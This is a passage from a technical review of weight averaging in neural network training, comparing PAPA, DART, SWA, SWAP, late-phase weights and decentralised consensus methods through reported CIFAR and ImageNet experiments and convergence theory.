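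Jain and colleagues observed that the gains from averaging disappeared early in training but persisted later. They attribute the early disappearance to a high learning rate, at which SGD leaves the flat solution and moves toward a lower training loss. The one-weight example shows the same pattern, though flatness plays no part in it. There, if the learning rate falls a hundredfold, the noise takes about 1,000 steps to return instead of ten.

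One result points to a lasting effect. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues trained five ResNet-18s with PAPA-all for 225 epochs and then let each continue alone with SWA. Across four learning-rate settings, the networks' mean accuracy was 0.46 to 0.85 points higher than that of networks that had never exchanged weights. Noise reduction can't account for this gain, because the noise returns within a few epochs and SWA removes most of it anyway. The earlier exchanges must have left the networks with better weights. Shared features could explain that, but so could a flatter region, or each network having benefited from the gradients of all five.

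### DART's theorem

Of these groups, only Jain and colleagues offer a proof about features. They adapted Shen and colleagues' model of learning, in which the task is to sort inputs into two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has two patches. One contains a useful feature, $y\,v_k$, where $y$ is the correct class and $v_k$ is one of $K$ orthogonal features. The other contains only random noise, with a total variance of $\sigma^2$ over $d$ dimensions. Some features are common in the training data and others are rare.

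A network with a single layer of filters learns the common features properly. For the examples with rare features, it memorises the noise instead, which lets it fit the training data but doesn't help with new inputs. The theorem concerns how long each kind of learning takes. In DART, $m$ branches each train with a different augmentation, which turns every feature into another one, and the method then averages their weights. With $n$ training examples, the times are proportional to:

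| What the network learns | Single network, no augmentation | Average of $m$ branches |
|---|---|---|
| A feature found in a share $\rho$ of the examples | $\dfrac{1}{\rho\,\sigma_0^{q-2}}$ | $\dfrac{K}{\sigma_0^{q-2}}$ |
| The noise in one example | $\dfrac{n}{\sigma_0^{q-2}\sigma^q}$ | $\dfrac{nm}{\sigma_0^{q-2}\sigma^q}$ |

Here $\sigma_0$ is the size of the initial weights, and $q$, at least 3, describes the shape of the units' response. If there are ten features and the rarest occurs in 1% of the examples, the branches learn that feature ten times sooner. They also take $m$ times longer to memorise noise, because each branch memorises different noise and averaging weakens what each one memorised.

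The first benefit comes from the augmentations, which make all features equally common. A single network trained on all the augmentations gets the same benefit without averaging. Averaging adds protection against memorised noise, which is closer to noise reduction across runs than to passing on features.

A further result concerns averaging at an intermediate epoch $T$ and continuing from there. Memorising a piece of noise then takes a time of

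$$T+O\!\left(\frac{n\,m^{q-2}d^{(q-2)/2}}{\sigma^{2q-2}}\right).$$

The second term is the time for a single network with its initial size $\sigma_0$ replaced by $\sigma/(m\sqrt d)$. In effect, averaging resets the memorised noise to a low level, and each branch must then build it up again. Jain and colleagues argue that in practice this delays memorisation more than a single average at the end does.

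The proof assumes that there are as many branches as features, that $d$ is much larger than $n^2$, and that the noise memorised by different branches is independent. Because of the last assumption, the proof does not cover SWA or an EMA, whose snapshots come from one run and resemble each other. The independence assumption may also be too strong for populations whose members all train on the same images, since they can memorise the same details. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues nevertheless think the theorem applies to PAPA-all and might extend to PAPA.

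Some of DART's experiments fit the theorem. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a single WideResNet with an EMA began to fall when training lasted longer than 300 epochs, while DART's gains held steady or grew. Accuracy also rose with the number of branches. Slower memorisation would explain both results, though neither measures what the networks memorised. The theorem fits less well with DART's lead over the EMA when all branches use the same augmentation, because the assumption of independent noise is then harder to justify.

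### A test with no hidden features

If averaging helps by mixing features, it should not help a network that has no hidden layers in which to learn them. To test this, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues ran PAPA-all on their single-layer digit classifiers (logistic regression), which had already averaged well when trained independently. They trained for ten epochs with one example per step and a constant learning rate, repeated the experiment ten times, and reported accuracy in per cent.

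| Method | Mean of the ten classifiers | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 92.76 | 93.62 |
| PAPA-all, averaging every epoch | 91.34 | 90.37 |

They concluded that PAPA's benefits are specific to deep networks. That agrees with the feature explanation, but the explanation predicts only no gain, and the merged model lost more than three points. Noise reduction doesn't predict a drop either, since both merged models should score about the same when the loss function is nearly parabolic.

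The one-point drop in accuracy within the PAPA-all row is also strange. The loss of logistic regression is convex, so a merged model's training loss cannot exceed the average loss of its members. Accuracy need not follow the loss exactly, but a drop this large suggests that something in the set-up, such as the very noisy single-example steps or the rescaling after each average, affected the result. The test is therefore weak evidence about deep networks.

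Recent theory explains why general proofs for deep networks are hard to find. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a collection of models as a probability distribution and looks for the distribution that gives the best combined model. An ensemble's output is a weighted sum of its members' outputs, so with the usual losses the training objective is convex. With added noise and a few further conditions, a known method for training all the members together then converges to the best distribution. This guarantee does not extend to averaged low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained to fine-tune a large model. Their average passes through the nonlinear network before it reaches the loss, so the objective is generally not convex. Lee and Ngo, who studied the averaging of finished models, also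 consider it unclear why a plain average of weights combines them so well.

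## When to average: throughout, early, late or once at the end

Averaging networks' weights during training can keep the networks close enough to merge, and it can also make them more accurate. These two effects are hard to tell apart when averaging follows one schedule from start to finish. Experiments that average during only part of a run can separate the effects. These experiments suggest that networks need averaging early in training to be mergeable, but that the best merged model may come from networks that train independently later in the run.

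### Averaging for part of the run

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues trained five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs and limited averaging to some of those epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 150 and again at epoch 225. Every run ended with a plain average of the five networks. The table gives the mean test accuracy of the five networks, then the test accuracy of the merged model, both in per cent.

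| Epochs with averaging | PAPA-all, members | PAPA-all, merged | PAPA-2, members | PAPA-2, merged | PAPA, members | PAPA, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–300 | 80.21 | 80.52 | 80.31 | 80.57 | 79.85 | 80.30 |
| 0–75 | 79.55 | 79.80 | 79.57 | 79.50 | 78.51 | 79.28 |
| 0–150 | 79.63 | 80.99 | 79.64 | 81.17 | 78.91 | 80.20 |
| 0–225 | 79.80 | 80.53 | 79.78 | 80.36 | 79.36 | 80.16 |
| 75–300 | 79.91 | 80.25 | 80.20 | 80.46 | 78.99 | 79.59 |
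| 150–300 | 74.73 | 74.98 | 78.03 | 78.01 | 76.22 | 1.06 |
| 225–300 | 64.90 | 66.32 | 76.12 | 76.43 | 77.61 | 1.00 |
| Never | 79.35 | 9.26 | 79.35 | 9.26 | 79.35 | 9.26 |

For PAPA, PAPA-all and PAPA-2, the members performed best with averaging throughout training. The merged models from PAPA-all and PAPA-2 performed best with averaging only in the first half. For PAPA's merged model, the two schedules were within 0.1 points of each other.

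The measures give different results because they capture the benefit of averaging at different times. Members that average throughout already have most of that benefit when training ends, so the final merge adds only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Members that stop averaging at epoch 150 train separately for the second half, and each picks up its own noise and memorised details. These make the members less accurate individually, but the final merge cancels much of their effect and adds 1.3 to 1.5 points. If the goal is a single network, the merged model's accuracy is the relevant measure.

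The first-half schedule's lead is suggestive at best. It is 0.5 points for PAPA-all and 0.6 for PAPA-2, each from one run, and two runs of default PAPA differed by 0.3 points. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues consider the PAPA-all difference insignificant. The lead also disappeared when they used a greedy soup to choose which members to average, which scored 79.60% for PAPA-all and 80.04% for PAPA-2. But the greedy soup chooses members using only 1,000 held-out images, and random error on a set that small is more than a point.

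Averaging only in the first quarter of training put the five networks in one basin but did not improve accuracy. The networks then trained apart for 225 epochs and still merged without damage. The merged models scored between 79.3% and 79.8%, about the same as the best of five independent networks (79.73%).

The learning rate probably explains why stopping at epoch 150 worked better than stopping at epoch 75. Networks that separate at epoch 75 spend another 75 epochs at the highest rate, where they move furthest, while those that separate at epoch 150 start just as the rate falls, so they can differ without drifting far. DART also starts its separate branches halfway through training, and Post-local SGD switches to local steps at the first learning-rate drop.

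### Why starting late fails

The worst schedules in the table are those that begin averaging late. When PAPA-all first replaces its members with their average at epoch 225, it combines five networks trained independently from different random starts, and the result is almost useless. Training continues at a learning rate of 0.001, and the members reach only 64.90%. When the first replacement comes at epoch 150, the learning rate is 0.01 and they reach 74.73%. At epoch 75 it is still 0.1, and they recover almost completely. A network can apparently recover from a destructive average only while the learning rate is high. PAPA-2 loses less because it averages two networks at a time.

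PAPA fails differently when its pull starts at epoch 225. Its members still reach 77.61% accuracy, but their merged model performs at chance. Because PAPA weakens the pull in proportion to the learning rate, each pull in the last quarter of training closes only 0.01% of the distance to the mean. About 5,800 such pulls would close less than half of the original distance, even if the gradients did not oppose them.

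A pull that starts at epoch 150 is ten times stronger at first. Without gradients, it would close more than 99% of the distance by epoch 225. The merged model still reached only 1.06% accuracy, probably because the gradients held each network in its own basin. The late pull also lowered the members' accuracy by three points compared with independent networks.

### Adding an average within each run

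The question of when networks should stop exchanging weights also arises when weights are averaged over time. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues combined PAPA-all with SWA in two ways, either stopping PAPA-all when SWA began, at epoch 225, or continuing it to the end of training.

| SWA learning rate and schedule | SWA alone, members | PAPA-all before SWA, members | PAPA-all before SWA, merged | PAPA-all throughout, members | PAPA-all throughout, merged |
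|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, linear | 80.62 | 81.08 | 79.16 | 81.54 | 80.53 |
| 0.05, cosine | 80.56 | 81.21 | 79.81 | 81.88 | 80.41 |
| 0.01, linear | 80.70 | 81.16 | 81.19 | 81.86 | 81.25 |
| 0.01, cosine | 80.77 | 81.62 | 81.87 | 81.80 | 81.30 |

Members trained with PAPA-all but without SWA averaged 80.21%, slightly below the best result for SWA alone. However, some of SWA's advantage may come from longer training. The networks without SWA trained for 300 epochs, while those with SWA trained for at least 450. The paper describes 225 epochs of ordinary training followed by 225 with SWA, which add up to 450, but gives the total as 550. Comparing SWA alone with SWA plus PAPA-all is fairer because both used the same schedule.

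The learning rate again determined how well networks merged after separating. At 0.05, networks that stopped exchanging weights before SWA lost 1.4 to 1.9 points when they merged. At 0.01 they lost nothing, and one setting produced the best merged model in the experiment, at 81.87%.

Continuing the exchanges raised the members' accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points in all four settings, but merging those networks produced models that were 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate than the members. Merging did not reduce accuracy in the main PAPA-all experiments, and the paper does not explain the difference.

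### One average after a shared start

Networks that share the first part of training can manage without any averaging until the end. Gupta, Akle Serrano and DeCoste (2020), in *Stochastic Weight Averaging in Parallel*, used this to speed up training. Their method, SWAP, has three phases:

1. All workers train one network together with large batches and a high learning rate, and stop before it fits the training set completely.
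2. Each worker continues alone from that network, with small batches, a lower learning rate and its own data order.
3. The method averages the workers' weights once and recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics.

On CIFAR-100, eight workers trained together for about 112 epochs and then separately for 10. On CIFAR-10, they trained together for about 108 epochs and then separately for 30. On ImageNet, two workers trained together for 22 epochs and then separately for 6. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

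| Dataset | Small batches throughout | Large batches throughout | SWAP, before averaging | SWAP, after averaging | Time, small batches | Time, SWAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.24 | 94.77 | 94.70 | 95.23 | 254 s | 169 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.01 | 75.84 | 75.74 | 78.18 | 574 s | 125 s |
| ImageNet | 76.14 | 75.86 | 75.96 | 76.19 | 235 min | 157 min |

The single average added 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet, enough to match small-batch training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and to beat it on CIFAR-100. SWAP finished sooner than small-batch training but used more compute, because it ran on more GPUs. Its GPU time (elapsed time multiplied by the number of GPUs) was about 2.7 times that of small-batch training on CIFAR-10, 1.7 times on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 times on ImageNet.

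Gupta and colleagues also compared SWAP with SWA on CIFAR-100. Small-batch SWA reached 79.09% accuracy in 849 seconds. SWAP reached 79.11% in 242 seconds when each worker trained alone for 40 epochs and contributed two snapshots. This result fits their argument that, after a shared start, every run moves around the same minimum with the same spread, so snapshots from different workers are as good as snapshots from different times. At this late stage, using several runs seems to have made training faster rather than improved generalisation.

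The benefit of averaging also depends on how noisy the weights are. When Gupta and colleagues applied SWA to a run that used large batches throughout, accuracy was 76.06% before averaging and 76.00% after, probably because large batches leave little noise to remove.

### Splitting only a few weights

The copies need not include the whole network. In *Neural Networks with Late-Phase Weights* (2020), von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a network normally for 120 of 200 epochs, then made ten copies of a small subset of its weights. For image classifiers, these were the weights that scale and shift the signals in the batch-normalisation layers, plus the final layer. Each copy trained on its own batches, while the rest of the network learned from all of them. The copies diverged only because their batches differed. After training, the method averaged the ten copies into one.

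The experiments used the same amount of training data for every method except the ensemble. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a WideResNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.16 | 81.35 |
| Ten copies of the small subset, from the start | 95.68 | 80.26 |
| Ten copies of the whole network, from epoch 120 | 96.32 | 82.17 |
| Ten copies of the small subset, from epoch 120 | 96.46 | 82.87 |
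| Ensemble of ten independent networks | 96.91 | 84.09 |

When the copies were averaged once at the end, making them at the start of training was worse than making none, and making them late was better. Copying the whole network helped less than copying a small part, probably because each full copy learned from a tenth of the data.

On CIFAR-100, the merged model reached 82.87% accuracy, slightly more than the 82.71% from averaging the ten copies' predictions. The independent ensemble was still 1.2 points ahead, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest that networks in different regions of weight space provide a benefit that copies in one small neighbourhood cannot.

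SWA provides some of the same gain as late copies. For a recurrent language model on Wikipedia text, late copies lowered the test loss from 1.663 to 1.633 bits per character. When the models with and without copies both used SWA, their losses were nearly equal, at 1.616 and 1.615. On the image datasets, late copies still improved accuracy over SWA alone, from 96.48% to 96.81% for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and from 84.01% to 85.00% for a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-100.

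The method also improved a fully trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Another 20 epochs with late copies raised its accuracy from 76.15% to 76.87%, compared with 76.62% after 20 more epochs of SGD.

### How close workers need to stay

Averaging can be partial as well as periodic. In decentralised training, each worker averages its weights with a few neighbours after every step, so the workers stay near their mean without matching it. In *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021) used this to vary the workers' distance from their mean, called the consensus distance, during one phase of training at a time. In the other phases, all workers averaged their weights exactly.

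The workers formed a ring and trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, with tenfold learning-rate drops at epochs 150 and 225. Kong and colleagues repeated the neighbour averaging until the distance between the workers fell to half or a quarter of its highest value in an uncontrolled run. Exact averaging throughout gave 92.82% accuracy with 32 workers and 92.71% with 64. The table shows the results of relaxing exact averaging in a single phase.

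| Phase with neighbour averaging | 32 workers, uncontrolled | 32, half the distance | 32, a quarter | 64 workers, uncontrolled | 64, half the distance | 64, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs 0–150 | 91.78 | 92.36 | 92.74 | 90.31 | 92.18 | 92.45 |
| Epochs 150–225 | 93.04 | 92.99 | 92.87 | 93.14 | 92.94 | 92.79 |
| Epochs 225–300 | 92.60 | 92.82 | 92.85 | 92.23 | 92.50 | 92.60 |

Inexact averaging between workers did the most harm in the first phase, where it lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage points with 32 workers and 2.4 with 64. The workers did not recover, even though they averaged exactly for the remaining 150 epochs. Extending the first phase to 250 epochs raised the 32-worker result only from 91.78% to 92.04%. The workers did not need to agree exactly to come close to the baseline. With 32 workers, reducing the distance between them to a quarter of its uncontrolled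 value was enough, and reducing it to an eighth or a sixteenth gave no clear further gain.

In the middle phase, more distance between the workers' models seemed to help. With 64 workers, accuracy rose from 92.71% to 93.14% when Kong and colleagues did not control the distance at all. They compare this to the benefit Lin and colleagues reported for Post-local SGD. But the evidence is limited to one dataset and one optimiser. Without momentum, the middle phase gave no gain over exact averaging. On ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet with small images, the differences in the later phases were within the variation between runs.

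A practical schedule is to limit the distance between workers in the first phase of training, then have each worker average only with its neighbours. With 32 workers and a limit of a quarter of the uncontrolled distance, this schedule reached 92.81% accuracy, the same as exact averaging throughout.

Kong and colleagues also derived how far apart workers can be without slowing optimisation. Decentralised training reaches the same convergence rate as averaging gradients at every step if the workers' mean squared distance from the population mean stays below

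$$\Gamma_t^2=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{L\,n}+\frac{1}{8L^2}\,\big\|\nabla f(\bar x_t)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of workers, $\sigma^2$ the gradient noise, $L$ an upper bound on the curvature of the loss and $\nabla f(\bar x_t)$ the gradient at the population mean. Where noise dominates, a tenfold cut in the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks the limit on the workers' squared distance tenfold, but shrinks their actual squared distance about a hundredfold, because it is proportional to $\eta^2$. Workers are therefore most likely to be too far apart early on, when the learning rate is high. The theorem covers optimisation speed, not test accuracy, which Kong and colleagues examined only by experiment.

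### Sparse contact and one final merge

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, tested a harder case, in which workers see very different data. They divided Tiny ImageNet among 32 workers so unevenly that some had images mainly from a few classes. Training lasted 300 rounds of 100 steps. In each round, a worker had a 20% chance of averaging its weights with those of one randomly chosen worker, which gave it about 60 exchanges in total. At the end, the method averaged all the workers' weights once.

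Before this merge, the individual networks did poorly on test images from all classes, hardly better than networks that had never communicated. The merge raised accuracy sharply, close to that of averaging all workers every round, and by Zhu and colleagues' formulas it needed about a tenth of the communication. When the workers had never communicated, their average was useless.

The result held for ResNet-18s with different random starts, for a pretrained vision transformer, with SGD and AdamW, and for several patterns of communication between workers. The size of the improvement depends partly on the uneven data. Each worker classifies some classes much more accurately than others, so a merge has more to combine than in PAPA, whose members all train on the full dataset. The experiments cover only image classification, and Zhu and colleagues chose the settings by test performance.

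The amount of contact is consistent with PAPA's threshold. If an exchange replaces a network's weights with the mean of the pair, and gradients add no new differences, a 20% chance of exchange per round shrinks the workers' typical distance from the mean by about 5% every 100 steps. This is equivalent to a pull of about 0.0005 per step, the weakest at which PAPA's networks still merged well. The agreement is only rough because the optimisers and data differ, but in both cases a little contact made the networks mergeable well before they became similar.

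Zhu and colleagues also tested when a fixed amount of full averaging helps most. They trained 16 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with sparse contact, except for one short window in which all the workers averaged every round. The later the window, the higher the final accuracy. Kong and colleagues found that the first phase matters most, but the two experiments measured different things. Zhu and colleagues scored the individual networks, which have little time to drift from their mean after a late window. A late window would therefore raise their scores even if it didn't improve the mean. When Zhu and colleagues tracked the merged model under sparse contact, it was better than the individual networks throughout training.

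In Kong and colleagues' first-phase test, the workers finished with 150 epochs of exact averaging, so any difference in accuracy had to come from a lasting effect on the shared weights. The data was divided evenly among the workers, and the learning rate fell during training.

Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical case for communicating late in training. They show that some distance between workers can speed up optimisation if it is small relative to the gradient at the population mean. That gradient shrinks as training converges, so the workers must move closer together. Kong and colleagues' limit on the distance also falls with the gradient, but Zhu and colleagues assume a constant learning rate, whereas a falling rate would itself bring the workers closer together.

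The theory fits the experiments only loosely. It assumes that all workers start from the same weights, while most experiments used different random starts. It also assumes a large learning rate and a loss that becomes sharper as it falls. For workers that never communicate, the theory's upper bound on the distance between them becomes infinite. This does not show whether they could merge, so the evidence that they cannot comes from the experiments.
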